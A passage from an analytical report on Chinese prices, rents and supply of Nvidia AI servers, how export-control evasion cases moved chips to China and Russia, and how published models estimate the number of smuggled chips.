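Chinese rents also raise doubts about the December price of B300 servers. SMM's quotes make it possible to calculate how many months of rent a server costs. On 15 September an H100 server cost 3.4 million yuan and rented for up to 85,000 a month:

3,400,000 / 85,000 = 40 months

The result for the H200 is almost the same. SMM's *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions* lists a server at 5.45 million yuan, and its *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a buyer and a supplier agreed that a rent of 134,000 yuan a month was workable. At that rate, the purchase price equals about 41 months of rent. In April, a B300 server priced at 7 million yuan rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month, so its price equaled about 37 months of rent at the highest rate.

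If the ratio had stayed at 40 months, a B300 server priced at 22 million yuan in December would have rented for 550,000 yuan a month. That is nearly $14 per GPU-hour, about twice the American rate. No rent close to this appears in any of the reports on Chinese B300 rents. Either rents had almost tripled since April, or few buyers paid 22 million yuan.

Some buyers might still pay that price because they want to keep their work off other people's servers or fear that rented capacity will disappear. But Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent eight B300s in the United States for about six years, probably longer than the chips' useful life. Resale value could also fall if the United States allows Blackwell sales to China, which 方 reports Donald Trump has suggested doing in two or three years.

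SMM warns that its H100 price was a single quote and needs more data. Its chief analyst for computing power said that transaction prices in the Chinese rental market were opaque and pricing methods inconsistent, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026).

SMM's September rents also look slightly lower than the Financial Times' June comparison would suggest. The 85,000 yuan a month for an H100 server is about $2.14 per GPU-hour. *H200 three-year closed listing at 157,000* gives SMM's rental index as 15.777 yuan, or $2.32, an hour on 30 September. The index is designed to include tax and to convert different chips into H100 units (SMM 2026). American H100s rented for $2.35 an hour on one-year contracts in March and $2.82 in Silicon Data's October series. The Financial Times compared prices on platforms, while SMM collects many quotes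 for whole servers on long contracts, which usually cost less per hour.

#### Delivery times

Delivery times help to show whether dealers can keep up with demand. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms get Blackwell chips by ordering through nearby countries*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in early 2025 Chinese buyers could get a Blackwell server within six weeks, at prices starting from $600,000. H200s were available immediately in orders of under 100, and larger orders took about a month. Dealers could clearly find chips, even though prices were high.

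By December 2026, resellers were quoting delivery times of several weeks or longer for B300s, and one had none to sell or rent. High prices and low stock together suggest a supply shortage more strongly than high prices alone. However, a surge in orders can also deplete stock, and buyers everywhere faced long factory waits for new B300s.

SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reports that in September a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for H100 servers on a three-month contract, 18% above the top of the usual range, and found none. A price series misses the information in a failed request like this because the request produces no price. Short contracts are harder to fill than long ones, though, and one failed request may just be bad luck.

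#### Older models

The number of A100s in China hardly depends on what smugglers bring in this year, so when A100 prices rise, the most likely reason is rising demand. Between late 2025 and June 2026, the price of an A100 server tripled, while the price of a B300 server doubled. A trader told the Financial Times that A100s sold almost as soon as he listed them, because companies had no choice but to buy old hardware.

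He attributes this to a shortage of new chips, which pushed buyers toward old ones. General growth in demand would have the same effect on the A100. Chinese-made chips can help distinguish the two explanations, because US export controls don't keep them out of China. If companies simply needed more computing power, rents for Huawei's Ascend chips should have risen along with Nvidia's.

Rents for Huawei's Ascend servers mostly didn't rise in September. SMM's quotes for servers with the Ascend 910B4 were unchanged at 20,000 yuan a month, and quotes for the 910B3 rose by 5% in one case and fell by 6% in another. But a customer offered 90,000 yuan a month for H100 servers, about 27% more than a similar customer offered in July. This supports the idea that Nvidia chips in particular were scarce. However, switching from Nvidia to Huawei requires adapting software, so Ascend rents might lag even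 if demand were growing for all AI chips.

The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. The monthly rent for an H800 server on an annual contract fell from 76,000 yuan in August to 69,000 in September, though a general shortage of Nvidia chips should have raised it. SMM thinks customers were moving to faster models. If so, part of the rise in H100 prices came from changing preferences and not from a smaller supply.

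Rising memory prices can also make servers more expensive, independently of chip smuggling. One seller told the Financial Times that they were pushing up his costs. In September, SMM quoted about 4,900 yuan for a 64-gigabyte module of the older type that A100 servers generally use. A server with a terabyte of memory needs sixteen of these modules, worth about 78,000 yuan, or 13% of the June price of an A100 server. An analyst should subtract the change in memory cost before attributing the increase in server prices to a smuggling crackdown.

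### When Chinese customs causes the shortage

The Chinese government also restricts imports of Nvidia chips because it wants companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. In January 2026 it reportedly told technology firms to pause their H200 orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). The US and Chinese governments had both approved H200 exports by April, but Reuters reported that no chips had arrived because they still disagreed on the conditions.

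In June, traders told the Financial Times that Chinese customs officers had been ordered to stop admitting H200s. udn also reports closer checks on the H20 and an import ban on a gaming chip that Nvidia had made for China. The H200 had been relatively plentiful in China, so its disappearance made the overall shortage worse.

The traders said buyers could still get H200s through unofficial channels, usually by buying them in Hong Kong and arranging their own transport across the border. But few dared to do this on a large scale. One trader was willing to break American rules but considered the Chinese authorities much harder to deal with.

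These import limits can make US controls look more effective than they are. Washington approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in 2026, according to The Insider. Some of the Chinese demand that those chips could have met went to the gray market instead. The price of an H200 server rose from about $250,000 in early 2025 to 5.45 million yuan ($800,000) in September 2026, even though Washington had become more willing to license the chip. Some of that increase reflected a worldwide rise, since H200 rents outside China had also more than doubled in 2026.

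The H200's price is therefore a poor measure of US enforcement. The B300's price is a better one because Washington doesn't license that chip for China at all, though it is still affected when H200 buyers look for an alternative. Reuters' sources cited uncertainty over H200 exports as one reason the B300's price rose in April.

### The remote-access rule as a test

The US Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November 2026 that should have affected the Chinese and foreign markets in opposite ways. Until then, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in data centers abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The rule requires suppliers to get a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know that the data center gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. About 750 H100s reach that limit, as do about 210 B300s at their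 rated 4-bit speed.

The limit applies to one data center or to several linked ones, National Law Review explains, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking who its customers are. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, The Vanguard USA reports.

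If the rule works, data centers abroad lose Chinese customers and have spare chips, so rental prices there should fall. Chinese companies that can no longer rent abroad should look for chips at home, which should raise rental prices in China. A change in worldwide demand would instead move both prices in the same direction.

The early evidence fits this prediction. CNBC's report of thousands of B300s for sale, relayed by Stan, came nine days after the announcement. Data centers in Asia also sought American customers for their spare capacity. The rent for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, in an index from Liquid Compute, a New York startup. In China, B300 rents rose by nearly 10% from mid-November to early December.

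Together, the two changes would raise Chinese rents by about 18% relative to foreign ones. This is a rough estimate, because the periods don't match and the Chinese figure comes from one reseller. Liquid Compute is building an exchange for computing capacity, so it benefits from attention to surplus chips. B300 rents outside China were still 58% higher than a year earlier, which would be unlikely in a market with a large surplus of unwanted chips.

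Liquid Compute's figures also start more than two weeks before the rule, when rents may already have been falling. Downing reports that by 9 November Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers. The quota could have freed capacity abroad before the government acted.

Nvidia made other changes at nearly the same time. On 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Mint. That would raise rents in China even without a remote-access rule. About ten days after the announcement, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The server halt came too late to explain the fall in American rents by 24 November, but it could explain part of the rise in Chinese rents by December.

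Expectations probably mattered as well. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days from 19 November to get a license, so many could keep their customers until February 2027. The sellers were apparently acting before they had to. One trader in China told the New York Post that supplies would run out in two or three months, according to Hindustan Times. A dealer who believes this has good reason to hold on to his servers, which makes them scarce immediately.

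Demand for Nvidia chips may have been falling at the same time. Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets toward Chinese chips. If these companies were buying fewer Nvidia chips, the rule and Nvidia's own restrictions must have reduced supply more than the 10% rise in rents suggests.

Server prices in China are much weaker evidence of the rule's effect than rents are. By early November, a B300 server already cost $2.8 million, or about 19 million yuan. The price rose by 14 million yuan between June and December, and roughly four fifths of that increase came before the announcement. Resellers also told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at around 22 million yuan for several weeks. Most of the increase therefore had earlier causes, although some news stories link the $3 million server to the November rule.

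The rule's clearest effect in its first weeks was a surplus of B300s outside China while buyers inside were paying several times the American price. If Goldman Sachs' account is right, some of the surplus B300s had already run in data centers, so the surplus would include both used and new Blackwell servers. An owner in Southeast Asia who has to sell now could get far more from a buyer in Shenzhen than from a lawful buyer.

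## How resold chips reach China, Russia and Iran

Nvidia chips have reached China in a student's luggage, in boxes with fake labels and, US prosecutors allege, in freight shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone along the way has to hide the chips' destination, whether a traveler, the owner of a front company, an insider at a server maker or a reseller in China. The best-documented cases involve new chips. In the other cases, the chips' condition is unstated, so none clearly involves used ones.

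### Travelers with a few cards

A Chinese student carried six Nvidia chips home from Singapore for about $100 a card, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024. Epoch AI lists them as A100s in one table and as H100s in another. They were more likely A100s, because Epoch AI counts the six as 1.9 H100 equivalents, and six H100s would count as 6.

If the six cards were A100s, most of the profit went to someone other than the student, who got $600. Vendors in Huaqiangbei were asking about $20,000 a card in 2023, roughly double the usual price, so the markup on six cards came to around $60,000. The case became public through the newspaper's reporting, and no prosecution seems to have followed.

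Luggage is impractical for larger orders. Moving 400 cards would take 67 such trips, and an eight-GPU server doesn't fit in a suitcase. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the trade grew from individual carriers into networks that move complete servers through countries such as Vietnam, Taiwan and Malaysia.

Many shipments are fairly small. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

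### Front companies that buy from American sellers

A front company gives the seller a plausible customer and hides the real one. Prosecutors allege that two men created Janford Realtor, supposedly a property business in Tampa, Florida, as a front and that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. Gerut (2025) reports in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* that the chips went from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand, and that federal authorities arrested four men in November 2025.

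Law enforcement stopped two more attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one involving 50 H200s. The government wants to keep the H200s through forfeiture.

The 400 A100s may be more likely to have been used than the chips in any other American case. The model was four years old when they shipped, and many owners were already replacing it. But they could also have been a distributor's unsold stock, and the published accounts don't establish which.

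The case of the Houston company Hao Global is much better documented, because its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

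The Wire China reports that Hsu bought these chips new from Lenovo, the computer maker, and agreed to take more than 7,000. The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 boards with H100s and cost $10.8 million. If each board held eight GPUs, that was 480 chips at $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, though the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

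Lenovo called this a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Because a sale within the United States needs no export license, sellers of used servers may also have little reason to ask what buyers do with the machines.

The second order was larger, at $55.6 million for 300 boards. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, funded the deposit by wiring Hsu $1.5 million two days before he paid Lenovo the same amount. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025.

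Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN" and that the shipments went to Canada as "adapters", probably on their way to China. They accuse Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, of directing the relabeling. Some pallets came from a vendor in Massachusetts, not Hsu, and those chips could have been new or used.

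A tip exposed the warehouse operation in May 2025, when agents learned of pallets of GPUs in New Jersey that were bound for China. They sent an undercover agent and removed the GPUs. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them, and someone linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. A team inspected the goods, and an associate then paid the ransom into an account the government controlled. Agents detained the shipment when three trucks arrived to collect the chips.

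Prosecutors charged Gong and a second man, Benlin Yuan, whom they accuse of organizing the inspection. Both have pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, puts the number of chips believed to have reached China at 1,776, about a quarter of what Hsu had agreed to buy.

Sellers sometimes stop such purchases themselves. The Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* concerns three people who allegedly sought chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. According to Gerut's account of the court papers, one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained chips that needed a license for China. A company's compliance checks blocked the purchase. The group then tried to order 500 more servers, but that deal also failed.

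Much of the evidence comes from the defendants' own messages. When one drafted a pitch to potential partners, another allegedly told him to delete every reference to China and said that nobody could use their conversation as evidence. Authorities arrested one defendant in March 2026 and the other two surrendered. Prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

### Server companies and false end-user papers

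An end-user statement names the company that will use the hardware and where it will run. Its reliability depends on the person who fills it in, and server companies are well placed to file a false one because manufacturers expect large orders from them.

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a server business in City of Industry, California. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, and the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced three charges over servers sent to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) dates the indictment to 29 September and the alleged purchases to 2023 and 2024. Lui has not been convicted.

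The servers held A100s, H100s and other chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) also lists two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 only went on sale in January 2025, so either the case extends beyond 2024 or the list contains a mistake.

STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) describes one transaction in the alleged scheme. In January 2024, Lui wrote to an associate that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers, and attached a form in which the company acknowledged that it could not send them on to restricted destinations. Later that month he ordered 27 servers with H100s from an American manufacturer for $7.614 million, or $282,000 each. They traveled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a packing list that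 repeated the restriction on China.

In March 2024 an associate allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. The indictment also cites bank records showing that Earthmade received more than $176 million between January and October 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, an unusual source of payment for AI servers.

The 27 servers were apparently new, since Lui ordered them from a manufacturer. At the same price, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, or 8,500 GPUs if each server had eight. This is only a rough estimate, because the A100 servers probably cost less and the $300 million may be a resale value.

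In the Earthmade case, an FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government, but the account of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China. STL.News probably confused this case with Supermicro's when it reported that the scheme used dummy servers to mislead inspectors. It attributed the claim to John Eisenberg, a Justice Department official, but his statement in the Earthmade announcement doesn't mention dummies, and he used almost the same words about Supermicro in March.

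The Supermicro case is the largest of the American prosecutions and involves new servers. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a co-founder of a US server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker directed a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The release calls the buyer Company-1 and doesn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro identified itself as the manufacturer in a statement, according to the Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Supermicro faces no charges and called the alleged conduct a violation of its policies.

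Many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors gave a definite value for only part of these shipments, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. That is more than three times what Hao Global exported or tried to export in eight months.

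The defendants' main obstacle was Supermicro's own compliance team. To deceive it, they allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of nonworking dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read the stickers could have missed the deception.

The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before then, so officials had suspicions the public didn't know about. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of B300s to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

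### Why the goods go through Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong

Before exports to Malaysia and Singapore began to require a license in November 2026, a smuggler needed only a believable customer there. The export to that customer looked lawful, and the smuggler then shipped the chips to China from a country where American agents have less power to search a warehouse.

In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals who lived nearby, alleging that they used freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia to get GPUs to China between October 2022 and July 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators reconstructed the shipments afterwards from shipping and payment records. Epoch AI's table lists the case as ALX Solutions, with about 1,600 H100s.

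The Decoder reports that Singapore accounts for about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue, but that most of the hardware never enters the country. An invoice to a Singapore company is therefore normal and is little evidence of where the servers are.

Singapore has its own fraud case over $390 million worth of servers, which Zuhair traces as far as Malaysia in *NVIDIA's "High-End" AI Servers Worth $390 Million Apparently End Up in Malaysia*. Two entries in Epoch AI's table, Aperia at $250 million and Li Ming at $140 million, add up to the same amount and probably describe the same servers. Together they represent about 15,600 H100s. Shipping the servers to Malaysia did not in itself breach US rules at the time, so whether those rules were broken depends mainly on where the servers went next.

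The United States has treated Hong Kong like mainland China for export control purposes since December 2020. Smugglers still seem to use it because Shenzhen is just across the border and Hong Kong has plenty of freight companies and warehouses.

The November 2026 rule closed part of the route, but it would not have caught Hao Global's first order, because Hsu claimed the user was American. India is not among the five countries the rule added, though C4ADS found restricted GPUs passing through the country.

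### From China to Russia and Iran

Russia can buy chips from resellers in China or from other countries that don't apply American sanctions. In the largest reported sale, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai sold more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100s to Russian companies between April and August 2024, according to a Bloomberg analysis of trade data described in Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*. If each server had eight GPUs, Russia received over 8,000 H100s, more than four times as many as Hao Global is believed to have sent to China.

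Nover considers it unclear what the United States could do about such a sale, because India isn't bound by American sanctions. The United States does claim that its export rules cover the reexport of these chips from India, but it would need India's help or some other leverage over the seller to enforce them. The servers' condition is unstated, but they may well have been new, since the H100 was less than two years old.

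The evidence for the Chinese route consists mostly of advertisements. WireScreen, which analyzes Chinese business records, studied several Chinese resellers that claim to supply restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* summarizes WireScreen's findings on one of them, Foshan Runli Technology.

Runli registered in Foshan, China, in 2017 and has run a shop on Alibaba for about four years. It opened a Russian-language channel on the messaging app Telegram in July 2023, and WireScreen counted dozens of advertisements for restricted chips and GPUs posted there since November 2025. On 15 September 2026, Runli offered one server with eight B300s. On 12 October, it offered 80 B300 servers, or 640 GPUs. It said they were in Malaysia and would travel through Hong Kong to Russia or another country by arrangement.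 The same day, it advertised two Lenovo servers with eight H200s each.

WireScreen could not confirm that any of Runli's shipments contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Runli may never have had the 80 servers to sell. Trade data show that the company sent semiconductors and servers to Russian customers over the past three years, but the records don't identify the processors' manufacturer. One customer was PSK Patriot, a St. Petersburg electronics firm that says it supplies equipment for Russian state defense orders. The European Union sanctioned PSK Patriot in October 2026.

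At the April price of $1 million each, which TechRadar uses, the 80 servers would be worth $80 million. That is a lot of stock for a small reseller to hold, so Runli was more likely passing on another dealer's offer, as vendors in Huaqiangbei do. The advertisement, as reported, doesn't give the servers' condition, but they can't have been old, since the first B300s shipped in September 2025.

Runli was clearly keeping track of American policy. On 19 November, the day the new rule took effect, it told its followers that holding stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed that the stock could be legally reexported. Reexporting the servers to Russia had never been legal under US rules, which have required a license for Russia since February 2022 and call for applications to be denied. The main change for Runli is that it can no longer lawfully buy or sell the servers inside Malaysia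 without a license.

Hong Kong's policy makes the route easier. Its government has said it will enforce United Nations sanctions on Russia but not Western ones, according to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026). The investigation concerns European chips and other technology, not data-center GPUs. The widely quoted figure that China supplies 88% of Russia's chips also covers chips in general, and it dates from the first half of 2023.

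Russian buyers also use Chinese companies to approach American sellers. TechRadar mentions a message, published by Gamers Nexus, in which a Chinese factory asked a US computer company for H100s and H200s on behalf of Russian customers. The company reportedly refused because its staff would have gone to prison.

The only evidence for Iran is a remark by a Shenzhen vendor, who told The Washington Post in November 2026 that Russians and Iranians buy Nvidia chips from him, Stan reports. He has no obvious reason to invent Iranian customers, though he may have wanted to sound well connected. The remark also doesn't specify which chips they bought. The Post found B300 servers, gaming cards and workstation cards on sale in Huaqiangbei, and the Iranians could have been buying any of these.

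### How much of the record concerns used chips

| Case | Chips | Dates | Legal status | How it came to light | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student from Singapore | 6, probably A100s | Reported in 2024 | No known charges | Press interview | Unstated |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | October 2024 to January 2025 | Four arrests in November 2025 | Federal investigation; agents stopped two later attempts | Unstated |
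| Hao Global | About 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered; 1,776 believed to have reached China | October 2024 to May 2025 | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty | Shipment detained in Atlanta, then a tip | New |
| Thailand orders | 750 servers, then 500; neither deal succeeded | From 2023 | Three people charged in March 2026 | Seller's compliance checks and defendants' messages | Apparently new |
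| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | October 2022 to July 2025 | Two people charged in August 2025 | Shipping and payment records | Unstated |
| Earthmade | Over $300 million of servers, some with A100s and H100s | 2023 to 2024 | Owner arrested in October 2026 | Emails and bank records | Apparently new for 27 servers; otherwise unstated |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | 2024 to 2025 | Three people charged; one pleaded not guilty | Federal investigation, with messages and surveillance video | New |
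| Mumbai to Russia | Over 1,000 servers with H100s | April to August 2024 | No known charges | Trade data | Unstated |
| Foshan Runli | 80 B300 servers offered; no confirmed shipment | October 2026 | No known charges | Telegram advertisements | Unstated, but recent |
| Shenzhen vendor | Nvidia chips for Russians and Iranians; model and number unstated | November 2026 | No known charges | Press interview | Unstated |

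None of the ten cases is known to involve used chips. The Supermicro case and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies diverting chips, account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions, and both companies' hardware came new from the manufacturer. Even if every other chip in the table were used, used chips would make up only 11% of the total computing power.

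The real share is probably much smaller, because that 11% also includes Hao Global's purchases from Lenovo. A100s are the chips most likely to be second-hand, and Epoch AI's table has only 466 of them: 400 from Janford, 60 from a Shenzhen merchant and six from the student. Together they equal about 147 H100e, or 0.05% of the total. Earthmade's A100s would add to this, but that case came after the table was compiled, and the number of chips is unknown.

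Prosecutors have little reason to mention whether a chip is used, because a used H100 needs the same license as a new one. They have to prove what the chip was and where it went. Some entries marked "Unstated" in the table may therefore involve used chips.

The cases also tell us little about used H100s, because most of the alleged shipments took place between 2023 and 2025, when the H100 was still new and few owners were ready to sell. An H100 server leased for three years in 2023 became available for resale only in 2026. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, says that most export investigations take years. The Earthmade indictment came two and a half years after the email about the 27 servers. At that pace, a case about used H100s smuggled in late 2026 would reach court in 2029.

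Investigators can also trace a new server more easily, because the manufacturer keeps the purchase order and the end-user statement. A broker's resale may leave far fewer records. The lack of used-chip cases is therefore weak evidence that smugglers avoid used chips, though the smaller premium on A100s in China is better evidence that they prefer new ones.

To help determine whether seized chips were used, Nvidia or the server's manufacturer could look up their serial numbers to see when each was first sold and to whom. If a seized H200 went to a cloud company in 2024 and turned up in a smuggler's warehouse a year later, it was probably used. Prosecutors could publish those dates without naming the first owner.

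## Estimating how many chips pass through resale

Available totals for chips smuggled into China come from models built on court papers and news reports. Epoch AI published the most detailed model in April 2026. It gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

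The estimate combines new and used chips but rests mostly on cases involving new ones. It excludes chips that Chinese customers use remotely in data centers abroad. It also excludes lawful resale outside China, for which no comparable estimate seems to exist.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips are smuggled into China by averaging two estimates, one based on alleged diversions from the lawful supply chain and the other on sales to users in China. The two should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold. (If a Chinese company smuggles chips for itself through a shell company, the shell company counts as the seller.)

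Both are Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the modeler chose, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The 90% interval contains the middle 90% of these totals. If the modeler's ranges are wrong, the interval will be wrong too.

### Starting from alleged diversions

The diversion side begins with the table of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. Epoch AI then makes two corrections that work in opposite directions. Some allegations may be false, or the chips may never have reached China, which lowers the total. Other schemes never came to light, which raises it:

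Estimate = alleged chips × share that really reached China / detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled computing power that journalists or authorities have discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives 1.13 million H100e, but Epoch AI's median for the diversion side is about 530,000.

The difference comes mostly from discounts that Epoch AI applies before dividing. For Supermicro, it counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers, because the indictment alleges that most of them reached China but gives a value for only some of those. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips, because they aren't necessarily in China. It also assumes that reporting in general is about 80% accurate.

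A rough calculation with the middle of each range gives 106,000 H100e for Supermicro, 55,500 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everyone else:

(106,000 + 55,500 + 30,000) × 0.8 / 0.25 = about 613,000

This is much closer to 530,000. The remaining gap would disappear if Epoch AI's middle value for Megaspeed were nearer 30,000 H100e, which would be reasonable given how indirect the evidence is.

The total depends heavily on one disputed company, Megaspeed. Each H100e accepted as real adds 0.8/0.25, or 3.2, to the total, which is about 435,000 without Megaspeed and about 790,000 with all of its missing chips.

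The detection rate affects the estimate even more. With the discounted cases fixed at about 153,000 H100e, a rate of 10% gives 1.53 million and a rate of 80% gives 192,000. This range covers nearly all of the published interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but as 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%, in a footnote. The footnote is probably closer to the range used in the model, because its median fits a lognormal distribution, which modelers often use for such quantities. The median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, which is 24.5% for the footnote's range and 28% for the main text's. The choice mainly affects the low end of the estimate, which is 255,000 H100e at a detection rate of 60% and 192,000 at 80%.

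Neither range comes from data on chips. Epoch AI bases its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades, such as drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. This argument is fair, since the Hao Global and Earthmade cases both became public long after the first chips had been shipped.

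But a single rate for all schemes is hard to defend. A rate of 25% means there are three H100e in unknown schemes for every one in a known scheme. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up about 90% of the table, so the unknown schemes would have to include several more of that size or a very large number of small ones. A company that buys billions of dollars of servers is probably easier to notice than a student with six cards, so the true rate may be well above 25% for the largest schemes and well below it for chips carried in luggage.

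Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. This is a little too confident, because its own interval leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000. The discounted cases give a more cautious minimum of about 153,000 H100e, though even those are mostly unproven.

### Multiplying vendors by chips per vendor

To estimate the resale side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds chips that reach users without going through a vendor. This method doesn't need a list of cases. Most of the inputs come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

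Grunewald and Fist estimate that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024. They started from the roughly 70 sellers that reporters had counted and assumed the true number could be half or double that, to allow for sellers without chips, duplicate shops and dealers who didn't advertise. Their range for sales is 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year, or 17 to 1,000 a month.

The middle values are again geometric means:

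Vendors: √(38 × 150) = about 75.5

Chips per vendor: √(204 × 12,000) = about 1,565

Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors and brokers, so the product has to be divided by 0.82:

75.5 × 1,565 / 0.82 = about 144,000 chips

Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips, and the CNAS figure, from Grunewald and Fist, is 136,000. The hand calculation falls between them but should not match either exactly, because Epoch AI's figure also includes diversion, while Grunewald and Fist made no correction for chips that bypass vendors and allowed for a separate smuggling route.

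Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vendors | 38 | 73,000 chips | 150 | 286,000 chips |
| Chips per vendor per year | 204 | 19,000 chips | 12,000 | 1.1 million chips |
| Share sold through vendors | 57% | 207,000 chips | 96% | 123,000 chips |

Knowing the exact number of vendors would therefore help less than knowing how many chips a typical vendor sells, but the evidence on that is thin. According to Grunewald and Fist, news reports suggest an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, the bottom of the range in both models. They extended the range upward because reporters had also heard of single orders for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some vendors described monthly orders in the hundreds.

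The wide range is defensible, since one large dealer can outsell fifty small ones. But most of the estimate comes from extending the range upward. If the average were about 200, smugglers would have sold roughly 19,000 chips in China in 2024.

Using the median for every vendor also understates the model's total. In a lognormal distribution, a few very large values pull the average above the median, here to about 2,700 chips per vendor. If each vendor's sales varied independently, large dealers would make up for small ones, and the total would be near 247,000 chips. If all vendors' sales rose and fell together, the median total would stay at 144,000. Epoch AI uses a mixture of the two, so its resale figure for 2024 should lie in between.

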